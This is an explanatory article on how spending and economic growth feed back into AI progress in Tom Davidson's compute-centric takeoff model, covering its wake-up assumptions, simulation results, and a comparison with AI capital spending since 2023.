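# The investment feedback loop in Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

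## What does Davidson's model forecast, and where does money enter it?

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of AI progress and economic growth. Tom Davidson designed it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It forecasts the time between AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, a period researchers call the takeoff. A short takeoff would leave governments and safety researchers little time to respond to warning signs, and would make it more likely that one company or country gets far ahead of the rest.

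Davidson announced a draft on 23 January 2023 in the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The web version, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, followed on 27 June. The much longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives the reasoning behind each input. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. Its announcement, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduces a website where visitors can change the inputs and see how the forecast changes.

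Money enters the model as spending on computing. The model has no variable for AI companies' revenue. Davidson mentions reinvested revenue and impressive demonstrations that attract outside investors as possible reasons for investment to rise, but models neither in detail and estimates only the overall pace of investment growth.

Davidson's model started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Bio Anchors), in which, as Epoch AI explains, she tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how fast training runs would grow and algorithms would improve, and estimated when the two together would meet that requirement.

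Davidson's January post describes two major changes to this scheme. First, progress in hardware and algorithms depends on how much the world spends on research, whereas Bio Anchors assumes steady exponential improvement. Second, AI systems that fall short of full human ability can take over part of the work, including part of the research that produces better AI, so progress speeds up further progress. With the same assumptions about training requirements, these changes move the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

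### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any work that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work, as well as the part of a plumber's job spent diagnosing the fault. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary adjustments and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. It can "readily automate" the task if there is also enough computing capacity to run enough copies to replace everyone doing it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It could be one system or many working together.

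Takeoff speed is the number of years it takes for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate to rise from 20% to 100%, so a larger number means a slower takeoff. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so the 20% mark corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson concedes that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A mark of 5% might reflect a few isolated successes such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

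The measure covers what AI could do, which may be well ahead of what employers and regulators let it do. In the January post, Davidson guesses that if AI remains under human control, its use would take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

Davidson represents AI abilities as amounts of computation so that a simulation can track them. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Algorithms also improve, so the same number of operations yields a better system. To account for this, Davidson uses "effective compute", which is physical FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020. If algorithms become ten times as efficient by 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten in 2020.

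Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks takes 1e32 effective FLOP (a 1 followed by 32 zeros), and that training AGI takes 1e36. The distance between these two requirements, called the effective FLOP gap, is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten).

Davidson says the evidence for the gap's size is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five OOMs. Another estimate uses human brains. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, and a very speculative extrapolation from there gives a gap of around two OOMs. But that argument puts all intelligence on a single scale, whereas computers have long beaten people at arithmetic while failing at much else. AI with such uneven abilities could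 do a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest. Davidson settles on four OOMs and regards anything from one to eight as plausible. At a constant number of OOMs per year, an eight-OOM gap takes eight times as long to cross as a one-OOM gap.

### Three factors, one of them money

How fast the world crosses the gap depends on how fast the largest training run grows. Davidson takes over from Bio Anchors an identity with three factors:

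effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms, and FLOP per dollar measures the quality of the hardware. The third factor is the budget. Because the three factors are multiplied together, a tenfold larger budget closes as much of the gap as a tenfold gain in algorithms. The budget depends on the world's total spending on computing and the share of the world's computing capacity that goes into the largest run. Davidson uses dollars as a stand-in for the quantity of chips, so spending that rises only because bidding has made chips more expensive does not count as growth.

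When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

This holds exactly for continuous growth rates, which Davidson uses throughout. A continuous rate g multiplies a quantity by e^g in a year. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%. Effective compute therefore grows at 110%, which multiplies it by e^1.1, or about 3, each year. (Ordinary annual growth of 110% would multiply it by only 2.1.) Dividing the continuous rate by 2.303, the natural logarithm of ten, converts it to orders of magnitude (OOMs), so 110% is about 0.48 OOMs a year. At that pace, closing a gap of four OOMs would take a little over eight years.

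In the years before the report, money was the largest of the three sources of growth. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give rough figures for the preceding decade and a guess at how the mix would change during takeoff.

| Source of growth | Preceding decade (OOMs a year) | While crossing the gap (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
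| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total effective compute | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Physical training compute thus grew by about 0.6 OOMs a year. Larger budgets accounted for 0.5 of that, which means spending on the largest run roughly tripled every year. Spending can't keep growing that fast for long, and Davidson expected it to slow once it was limited by company finances or the number of AI chips in the world. He expected AI's contribution to research to more than make up for the slowdown.

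The simulation starts with slower algorithmic progress than the slides do. Davidson follows Cotra in assuming that the algorithms relevant to AGI double in efficiency only every two and a half years, or 0.12 OOMs a year. One reason is that researchers get quick feedback on established benchmarks but would not get it on something nobody has built before. If this rate is right, spending accounted for about 70% of the growth in effective compute over the decade, compared with half on the slides' figures.

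### One timestep and three loops

At each time step, the simulation multiplies the three factors to get the effective compute of the largest training run. It uses this to calculate the share of tasks AI can perform, which is 20% at 1e32, 100% at 1e36, and interpolated in between. It also checks whether there is enough computing capacity to run the AIs that would replace people in those tasks, but this requirement rarely limits automation.

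*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, which are formulas that turn inputs into output. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research, and each combines physical capital, human labour and AI. When AI takes over some tasks, people move to the others. In Davidson's simplest illustration, which leaves out capital, AI takes over half of all tasks, so people can put twice the effort into each remaining task, and output at least doubles. Running more AIs raises output further, but only up to a point, because the tasks people still do become a bottleneck. The full model adds another bottleneck, tasks that only machines and equipment can do.

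The results change the three factors for the next step. Research raises the efficiency of software and hardware. The output of goods and services determines gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, and GWP affects how much the world can spend on computing. The program then multiplies the three factors again.

This cycle contains three feedback loops, one for each factor. In the software loop, better algorithms make training runs more effective and let existing chips run more AIs, which do more of the research on algorithms. These improvements take effect immediately on all the chips already in use.

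In the hardware loop, AI does more of the research on chips, so each dollar buys more computation. Larger training runs follow, and they produce AI that can do still more of that research. This loop is slower because factories have to make the new chips before anyone can use them.

In the investment loop, automation raises GWP, higher GWP raises spending on computing, and that spending pays for larger training runs and more running AIs, which automate more work. The model also has investment grow faster after "wake-up", Davidson's term for the moment when important actors recognise what AI could do. The model assumes this faster growth in spending, whereas the loop raises spending through economic growth.

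Researchers have continued to study this link between growth and investment. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, includes a feedback loop from economic growth to AI investment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites newer work by Davidson and colleagues that treats AI as one sector in an economy-wide loop.

### The forecasts of 2023

With Davidson's best guess for every input, takeoff lasts about five years. Because most inputs are very uncertain, Epoch AI also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from ranges Davidson had chosen. Among the simulations that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

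The median is shorter than the best-guess result for two reasons. Davidson rejected combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The random draws also allow AI research to be easier to automate than other work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

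Davidson's personal forecast had nearly the same median, three years, but a wider spread. He put a 10% chance on less than about four months and 10% on more than 20 years. The wider range allows for sudden jumps in ability, which the model cannot represent, and for delays in building and deploying AI systems.

These forecasts are all from 2023 and rest on a great deal of guesswork. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer agrees with prevailing opinion, and noted that the forecast of 2043 agreed with it very well. Alexander was less suspicious of the takeoff forecast because there was no prevailing opinion for it to match. This gives some reassurance about bias, but doesn't show that the inputs are accurate. Davidson calls the numbers for investment growth in *Takeoff speeds report* "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant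 empirical data". The model does not explain why companies or governments would choose to invest, and Davidson describes the assumptions it uses instead as "hacky".

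## How does economic growth raise training spending, and how does that differ from "wake-up"?

An appendix to *Takeoff speeds report* splits the budget for the largest training run into three parts:

training spending = GWP × computing share × training fraction

The computing share is the part of GWP that the world spends on computing, and the training fraction is the part of the world's computing capacity that goes into the largest run. With a GWP of $100 trillion, a computing share of 1% and a training fraction of 0.1%, the run would cost $1 billion. Growth rates add here too:

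g(training spending) = g(GWP) + g(computing share) + g(training fraction)

The investment loop raises training spending through GWP. If GWP doubles while the computing share and the training fraction stay the same, the training budget doubles. Wake-up makes the computing share and the training fraction start to grow faster.

This equation treats each year's computing capacity as if the world built all of it that year. In the simulation, chips accumulate:

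capacity next year = capacity this year + GWP × computing share × FLOP per dollar

compute in the largest run = capacity × training fraction

Economic growth affects training runs with a delay. When chip purchases start growing faster, total capacity at first grows at close to its old rate, because one year's purchases are only part of the stock. Davidson says this delay makes takeoff slightly slower. Raising the training fraction has no such delay, since it redirects existing chips. The stock also includes chips unrelated to AI, which Davidson considers a weakness of the model.

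### From higher output to more automation

To show how automation raises output, Davidson starts with a simplified production function:

Y = K^0.5 · L^(0.5(1−f)) · C^(0.5f)

- Y is GWP.
- K is the physical capital, such as machines and buildings, that produces goods and services.
- L is the human labour that goes into them.
- C is the effective compute that runs AIs doing this work.
- f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated, from 0 to 1.

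In this equation, half of the world's income goes to capital and half to cognitive work, and f sets how the second half is divided between people and AIs. The equation becomes a standard formula for output from capital and labour when f is 0, because compute drops out, and compute replaces labour when f is 1. Davidson leaves out physical labour, so every task is either work for machines or cognitive work that AI could eventually do.

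When GWP rises, the world buys more chips. Some go into a larger training run, and the resulting AI can do tasks that earlier systems could not, so f rises. Others run more copies of AI, so C rises and more work gets done on each automated task. The increases in f and C both raise GWP, which pays for more chips.

When AI has automated a fixed fraction f of tasks, it contributes 0.5 × f × g(C) to GWP growth, where g(C) is the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson uses 100% as a round figure for g(C), so AI adds half a percentage point of growth for every 1% of tasks it has automated. Larger training runs increase this contribution by raising f, which shifts weight from slow-growing human labour to fast-growing compute.

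The full model replaces the simplified equation with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, which adds the bottleneck from tasks that AI can't yet do. In Davidson's version without capital, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and, with the best-guess strength for the bottleneck, at most 1/(1−x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8. Running more AIs moves output towards the top of the range, but raising that limit requires a training run large enough to automate more tasks.

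Capital remains a bottleneck even after AI can do all cognitive work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold. *Takeoff speeds report* puts the increase at about fourfold. Higher output pays for more capital, so this limit rises over time. But in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, labour and general productivity follow preset paths. AI in the simulation speeds up research on chips and algorithms, but not research in medicine, energy or anything else that might raise GWP.

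### Why a larger economy buys more chips

Davidson assumes that when GWP growth speeds up, every sector, including chip manufacturing, speeds up by the same amount. This matters because Davidson expects chip supply, rather than money, to limit computing after wake-up. If the world grew richer without building more chip factories (fabs), the extra spending would mostly raise chip prices. The loop works because AI makes the economy more productive, and a more productive economy can also build more fabs.

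In an example from Davidson, automation raises GWP growth from 3% to 7%. Training spending then also grows four percentage points faster, which adds about 0.017 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. After five years the budget would be about 22% larger than without the extra growth, whereas the full effective FLOP gap is a factor of 10,000. Under the simplified equation, AI could add those four points after automating only about 8% of tasks, though bottlenecks would raise this percentage.

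Davidson considers the equal-speed assumption conservative because, with demand for computing so high, companies would probably direct a disproportionate amount of AI labour to building fabs and getting more chips out of existing ones. The simulation concentrates AI labour on hardware and software research, but not on chip production. If AI proved especially useful in fabs, the loop would be stronger than in the model.

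The definition of output also makes a large difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which output pays for the computing used for experiments, training and running AI. Its output variable, Y, can stand for either GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. A firm's revenue can grow tenfold while GWP hardly moves. In Davidson's model, a firm that reinvested this revenue in chips would mostly raise the computing share and would have little effect through the loop, which depends on GWP.

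### What changes at wake-up

Davidson's case for wake-up compares the market for AI chips, which he put at about $20 billion a year, with the tens of trillions of dollars a year that he believed AI short of AGI could add to GWP. He expected governments, technology companies and militaries to recognise this value by the time AI was producing it, and probably much earlier, after seeing impressive demonstrations. They would then expand investment about as fast as they could.

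Davidson's simulation triggers wake-up when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Automating that share is worth about $3 trillion a year, based on the same calculation that puts 20% at $10 trillion. Takeoff starts at 20%, so wake-up normally comes first.

The growth rates in *Takeoff speeds report* then change as follows.

| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Doubling time afterwards |
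|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research spending | about 4% | 17% | 4 years |
| Software research spending | 20% | 25% | 3 years |
| World spending on computing | 6% (chip industry revenue, 2012–2020) | 22% | 3 years |
| Training fraction | constant from 2030 | about 75%, up to a cap | 11 months |

Faster research improves algorithms and FLOP per dollar, so wake-up affects all three factors in effective compute. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research has produced roughly 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar, and Davidson assumes 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of cumulative software research.

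Of the 22% growth in world spending on computing, three points are ordinary GWP growth. The remaining 19 points come from a rising computing share. Since dollars stand for chips in the model, 22% is really a guess about how fast the world could expand chip production if it tried very hard. Davidson reached it by averaging the midpoints of three ranges:

- **TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer:** Its revenue grew at 14% from 2011 to 2021 and at 29% from 2019 to 2021. Davidson took 15–30% from this. TSMC can win customers and hire experts from rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do. On the other hand, demand after wake-up would be much stronger.
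- **Munitions in the Second World War:** Output mostly grew at between 20% and 45%. Davidson took 20–30%, because chips have a far more complicated supply chain and countries could convert existing factories to make munitions.
- **Building a fab:** This takes two to five years. If the number of fabs doubled in the time it takes to build one, growth would be between 14% and 35%. Davidson thought this assumption aggressive and took 10–25%.

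The midpoints average about 22%, and Davidson would be surprised by a figure below 10% or above 40%. None of these cases closely resembles a worldwide rush to make AI chips, so the wide range is more informative than the average.

Davidson explains why supply would be the limit by imagining a buyer who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips at the time. Nvidia, which dominated the market, had data-centre revenue of about $10 billion in 2022, so the buyer would have had to settle for chips much less suited to AI or wait for manufacturers to expand. More money would speed up the expansion a little, but it would still take time to build fabs and train new engineers.

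### The training fraction and its conflicting rates

The training fraction grows much faster than chip production because a company can enlarge its biggest run without anyone making more chips. Davidson estimates that this fraction grew at about 150% a year between 2012 and 2018, or tenfold every 18 months. He expects slower growth after wake-up because spreading one run over ever more chips is difficult and manufacturers would need time to switch production to AI chips.

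Growth stops when the largest run uses about 10% of the world's annual computing capacity, for example 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 the largest known run was three to four orders of magnitude below this limit, but Davidson expected the gap to shrink to one or two by 2030, because training runs would grow faster than the total supply of chips.

The sources give different rates for the fraction's growth. Davidson writes that it will grow "by ~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but a continuous rate of 72% only doubles it each year, and tripling takes 110%. The discussion in *Takeoff speeds report* arrives at 110%, or one OOM every two years, but its summary uses 75%. The lower rate fits Davidson's other figures better. Adding 75% to the growth in chip production, hardware and software gives just under 0.7 OOMs a year, the initial speed Davidson reports for crossing the gap through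 human investment alone. Using 110% would give about 0.8. If the fraction has room to grow by one OOM, that growth lasts about three years at 75% and about two at 110%.

After wake-up, the budget for the largest training run grows at 97% a year, or 0.42 OOMs a year, because world spending on computing and the training fraction are both rising. This is slightly slower than the 0.5 OOMs a year of the decade before the report. Once the training fraction reaches its cap, growth falls to 22% a year, plus whatever the investment feedback loop adds.

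### Faster growth, but no sudden jump

In the simulation, wake-up changes only how fast spending grows. There is no one-off jump in investment, so hardware research spending is the same on the day of wake-up as the day before. A year later it is 19% higher, whereas at the old growth rate it would have been 4% higher.

Davidson worried that this was too conservative for hardware research. FLOP per dollar depends on cumulative research, and a change in the growth rate of annual spending takes a long time to show up in the growth of the total. If annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%. A sudden doubling of annual spending would bring cumulative growth to 10% at once, because each year's research would add about 10% to the total instead of about 5%. Davidson found a jump of more than twofold plausible, but doubted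 that the field could use so much money well so quickly.

Spending also has upper limits, and the figures for these conflict too. *Takeoff speeds report* caps the computing share at 10% of GWP, but later includes the question "Why 30%?" and uses 30% in a calculation. Davidson caps the largest training run at about 1% of GWP, which matches a 10% computing share multiplied by a 10% training fraction. For hardware research, the cap is 3% of GWP in the long report and 1% in the web version.

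These discrepancies probably matter little for takeoff speed. In most simulations AGI arrives before spending on computing reaches its cap, and hardware research growing at 17% would take about 15 years to reach even the 1% limit. The rate for the training fraction matters more, because that fraction can reach its cap within a few years.

### How the two mechanisms differ

The loop and wake-up can both speed up spending at once, so rising training budgets alone would not show which was responsible. The loop runs throughout the simulation, and its strength depends on how much AI has automated. In the simplified equation, AI adds about three percentage points to GWP growth at the 6% trigger, and so to the growth of spending. Wake-up adds 19 points through the computing share and about 75 through the training fraction. The loop's contribution does not match the 22% growth in world computing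 spending until AI has automated about 45% of tasks, or more once bottlenecks take effect.

Wake-up happens only once. Afterwards, the computing share grows 19% a year until spending reaches a cap, whether AI can do 10% or 70% of cognitive tasks. The loop has no such cap, though scarce human labour and physical capital can slow it. Each new round of automation can raise GWP again. The spending caps are percentages of GWP, so economic growth also raises them in dollar terms.

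The date of wake-up depends on when AI reaches the 6% mark, so anything that speeds up AI progress, including the investment loop, brings it forward. The extra spending after wake-up then leads to more automation. But Davidson chose the growth rates of spending after wake-up in advance, and further automation does not change them.

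## How much does takeoff speed depend on the loop?

In the simplified model, the loop adds 0.5 × f × g(C) to the growth of spending on computing, where f is the automated share and g(C) is the growth rate of effective compute. With g(C) at about 100% a year, the loop adds 10 percentage points at the start of takeoff, when f is 20%. When f reaches 45%, it adds 22 points, which matches the growth from human investment after wake-up.

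While the training fraction is also rising, the loop would have to add 97 percentage points to match the other contributions. Even if every task were automated, it would add only 50 unless effective compute grew faster than 100%.

AI overtakes human investment earlier in research. In *Takeoff speeds report*, AI adds f × g(C) to the growth of research inputs in software and 0.7 × f × g(C) in hardware. After wake-up, human inputs grow at 25% in software and 17% in hardware, so AI's contribution matches theirs in both fields when it has automated about 25% of the tasks.

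Most of the difference comes from capital. Davidson assumes that machines and buildings account for half of the input to producing goods and services, 30% of the input to hardware research and none of the input to software research. AI takes over only the cognitive work, so it has less effect on GWP than on research.

Bottlenecks raise these thresholds because extra compute adds less and less while people still do the other tasks. Davidson suggests that about 35% might be more realistic for software. That figure also allows for an effect in the opposite direction, since growth in human inputs matters less as people do fewer of the tasks. Davidson says only that bottlenecks would make the 45% threshold somewhat higher.

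The loop therefore becomes strong fairly late. If tasks were spread evenly across the gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs), AI would reach 45% after 1.25 OOMs. The model assumes that each OOM adds more tasks than the one before, so AI reaches 45% later than that. Research tasks are automated sooner because the model makes them slightly easier to automate. In Davidson's example, AI has automated 40% of research tasks by the time it can automate 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

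### How much the loop amplifies growth

The thresholds treat g(C) as fixed, but faster spending growth raises g(C), which raises GWP growth again. The following calculation, which is not Davidson's, adds up this feedback while holding f and the growth of capital constant. If effective compute would grow at a rate x without the loop, then

g(C) = x + 0.5 × f × g(C)

g(C) = x / (1 − 0.5f)

So the loop multiplies the growth rate of effective compute by 1/(1 − 0.5f). The last column below shows the result if capital had time to grow as fast as output.

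| Share of tasks automated | Multiplier, capital growth fixed | Multiplier, capital keeping pace with output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 45% | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| 100% | 2 | no limit |

If capital growth is fixed, the loop shortens the crossing by a fraction equal to half the average value of f over the gap. That average would be 0.6 if tasks were spread evenly. It is lower if later OOMs unlock more tasks, but it can't fall below 0.2. The loop alone would therefore shorten the crossing by 10% to 30%, so a crossing that would take eight years without the loop would take 5.6 to 7.2 years with it. This estimate leaves out bottlenecks and the time new chips take to increase the total stock, both of which weaken the loop.

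Reinvesting in capital strengthens the loop, because higher GWP pays for more machines and buildings, which raise GWP further. If capital grew as fast as output, AI's contribution to GWP growth would double to f × g(C), and the multiplier would become 1/(1 − f). At full automation (f = 1), the multiplier has no finite value, so growth would keep accelerating.

The full model doesn't get that far during takeoff. *Takeoff speeds report* explains that automation at first raises output and reinvestment, but cognitive work eventually becomes so abundant that more of it hardly raises GWP, and reinvestment levels off. In the model, capital takes many decades to start doubling every year because general technology improves along a preset path. Davidson considers this unrealistic and expects that billions of AGIs would much sooner design robot factories that could replicate themselves within a year.

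### Simulations with and without automation

Davidson first estimates takeoff from human investment alone, using a toy model that adds up growth rates. Effective compute grows at about 0.7 OOMs a year while the training fraction is rising and about 0.4 afterwards. It averages about 0.5, so crossing four OOMs takes eight years. The full model includes more bottlenecks and delays, which lengthen this to about 12 years. Adding AI automation shortens takeoff to about five years.

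*Takeoff speeds report* compares five scenarios, each with and without the effects of automation. The short, medium and long scenarios differ in how soon AGI arrives. The aggressive and conservative scenarios use inputs that make takeoff faster and slower, respectively.

| Scenario | Takeoff with automation (years) | Takeoff without automation (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
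| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

The medium scenario takes 14.0 years without automation, compared with 12 years in Davidson's summary. Overall, Davidson estimates that automation makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast.

Oddly, without automation, takeoff takes longer in the short scenario than in the medium one. This is probably because when AGI needs little compute to train, the world can train it before there are enough chips to replace every worker. Research employs far fewer people, and going from automating 20% of research tasks to automating all of them takes only 8.8 years in the same scenario. If this explanation is right, spending on computing would matter mainly because it pays for running AIs, rather than for larger training runs.

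The runs without automation remove its effects on GWP, hardware research and software research all at once. The comparison therefore shows that the three loops together save nine years in the medium scenario, but not how much the investment loop contributes.

The Monte Carlo results give a better indication. Davidson reports how fast hardware, software and GWP were improving at various times before full automation.

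| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar (years) | Doubling time of software (years) | Doubling time of GWP (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Converted to annual growth rates, the model's GWP figures are about 3% ten years before full automation, 8% five years before and 29% two years before. The extra growth from AI therefore exceeds the 22 points from human investment only in roughly the last two years.

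Between ten years and two years before full automation, GWP growth rises by about 26 percentage points, while hardware and software growth each rise by about 35. If all the extra GWP growth reached training budgets, it would account for a little over a quarter of the combined increase in the three rates. Over the following year, hardware and software growth speed up enormously, and GWP growth's share of the further increase would fall to about an eighth. These figures are rough because each median comes from a different simulation and part of the increase in hardware and software growth comes from wake-up. The delay before new chips enlarge the total stock would make the loop's share smaller.

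A direct test would keep the automation of hardware and software research, but calculate chip purchases as if GWP were still growing at its ordinary 3%. Comparing the result with the usual five years would show how much time the investment loop saves. The opposite test, with the investment loop on and research automation off, would also be useful, and its result could be compared with the 14-year case. The two tests could give different answers, because each loop strengthens the others. Both tests should leave the investment rates after wake-up unchanged. Measuring the effect of those rates would require a separate run at the old rates.

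### The inputs that matter most

Davidson also examined the inputs one at a time, moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. These seven had the greatest effect on takeoff speed, in order:

1. The compute needed to train AGI.
2. The size of the effective FLOP gap.
3. How much doubling the research effort speeds up research, given that some of the work overlaps.
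4. How much software improves for each doubling of cumulative research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
6. How severely the tasks people still do hold back research.
7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by spending longer on each problem.

The list includes neither an investment growth rate nor the 6% threshold for wake-up. Four of its seven items concern research directly. It also omits the strength of the same bottleneck in producing goods and services, which determines how much automation raises GWP. This is indirect evidence that takeoff speed depends more on the research loops than on the investment loop.

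The ranking is weaker evidence about investment as a whole. Changing the investment growth rates one at a time can't show what would happen if they all rose together. Davidson thinks they would probably rise together, and the Monte Carlo analysis strongly correlates them. An input's rank also depends on how wide a range Davidson gave it. Software returns, for example, run from 0.8 to 5 doublings per doubling of research. Epoch AI calls the parameter analysis on its website "superficial".

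Lowering the wake-up threshold would have mixed effects. It would give faster investment more time to build up before takeoff, which would help hardware research, since that responds slowly. But the largest training run would also use a larger share of the available chips before takeoff began, leaving it less room to grow afterwards.

### When spending dominates

Spending matters most when the effective FLOP gap is small. If the gap is two OOMs and the training fraction can still rise tenfold, that increase alone covers half the gap. In the toy model, crossing the gap takes two to three years. Growth in world spending on computing covers roughly another 0.3 OOMs over three years, so spending accounts for about two thirds of the crossing. Most of that comes from companies redirecting existing chips to training, which would happen even if AI had no effect on GWP. The investment loop has little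 time to take effect because extra purchases only gradually increase the total stock of chips.

*Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which one large buyer makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and uses it to make the largest training run 100 times as big. Davidson's best guess is that increasing the training fraction that much would take several years, but he finds one year conceivable. Automation may matter little in such conditions. In the aggressive scenario above, takeoff takes only 0.9 years without automation, so automation can save at most a few months.

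A faster takeoff is more likely if AGI is easier to train. The gap can't be larger than the distance between current training runs and AGI, and the largest run will probably still use only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts. In a second Monte Carlo analysis, Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 1e36 FLOP to about 1e31, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

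Scaling up training runs early can therefore slow takeoff. Once a company's largest run uses most of the available chips, the company can't get another quick increase by raising that share. At the toy model's rates, a four-OOM gap takes about ten years to cross if the training fraction is already at its cap, about eight if it can rise tenfold, and just under six if it can rise a hundredfold.

Davidson's forecast that this room would shrink by 2030 rests on two rough estimates. The largest training run in 2030 would cost about 400 times the roughly $10 million spent to train Google's PaLM language model in 2022, while the supply of suitable chips would grow only about fivefold. Spending would therefore outgrow chip supply by a factor of 80, or about two OOMs. But Davidson doesn't conclude that companies should scale up early, because larger training runs could trigger wake-up sooner and bring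 AGI forward by many years, leaving less time for safety research and other preparations.

### Takeoff speed and the date of AGI

A change that brings AGI forward shortens takeoff only if it speeds up progress after the 20% mark. Faster progress before that mark makes takeoff start and end sooner.

Davidson gives two reasons why the model predicts AGI earlier than Bio Anchors does. AI systems short of AGI speed up research and raise GWP, which brings the date forward by about six years. Faster growth in the share of GWP spent on the largest training run brings it forward by about two more. Other parts of the model delay AGI, so the net change in the best-guess date is six years, from 2050 to 2044. The estimate for pre-AGI systems combines all three loops, so, like the takeoff comparisons, it doesn't isolate the effect of the investment loop.

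If AGI always needs 1e36 effective FLOP, a larger gap slows takeoff but makes AGI arrive earlier. AGI arrives earlier because a larger gap means AI can do 20% of tasks with less training, so it starts speeding up progress sooner. Takeoff still lasts longer, because its starting point moves earlier by more than AGI's arrival does.

### Chip factories and deployment delays

The model may understate the investment loop because it assigns no extra AI labour to chip factories. *Takeoff speeds report* also acknowledges that the model separates chip design from manufacturing too sharply. A new type of chip may need a new factory, so AI that helps with one will often help with the other.

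The model omits AI's contribution to research outside computing. Davidson expects this contribution to matter less at first than AI's direct role in producing goods and services. Doubling the inputs to production doubles output immediately, but doubling research effort only speeds up technological progress, which takes years to double output.

Deployment delays would weaken the loop. If businesses take years to adopt AI, the extra output that pays for more chips will also arrive years later. The model assumes that companies start using AI as soon as it can do a task profitably, and that the people it replaces immediately move to other work. Davidson says this strongly suggests that the simulated GWP growth rates are too high.

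Davidson expects shorter adoption delays in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and don't depend on winning the trust of ordinary customers. Slow adoption would therefore weaken the investment loop more than the research loops. A chip industry that adopted AI quickly could still expand while the rest of the economy lagged. The model can't represent this because it speeds up every sector by the same amount.

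## Has AI investment since 2023 behaved as the model assumes?

Davidson's model doesn't calculate whether investing in AI would be profitable, so spending speeds up at wake-up regardless of how much companies expect to earn. The main objection is that companies may not capture the value they create. If several companies sell similar AI, competition may push prices down towards the cost of running it. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and investors might refuse to fund the next, larger training run.

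When a reader asked about profit incentives, Davidson called their absence from the model a significant weakness. AI companies might be unable to raise money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, even after many important actors had woken up, and takeoff would then be slower than the model predicts. Davidson mentioned that Epoch AI was working on a model that would derive investment from future profits, but didn't argue that such a funding limit was unlikely.

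A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* wanted more validation of the model and suggested running it from 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. The reviewer also asked for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The record since 2023 allows a partial check of the model's investment assumptions.

### Spending, computing power and revenue

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capex by the first four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. These four expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, compared with about $250 billion in 2024. That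 is a continuous growth rate of about 54% a year, well above the 22% that Davidson assumes for world spending on computing after wake-up.

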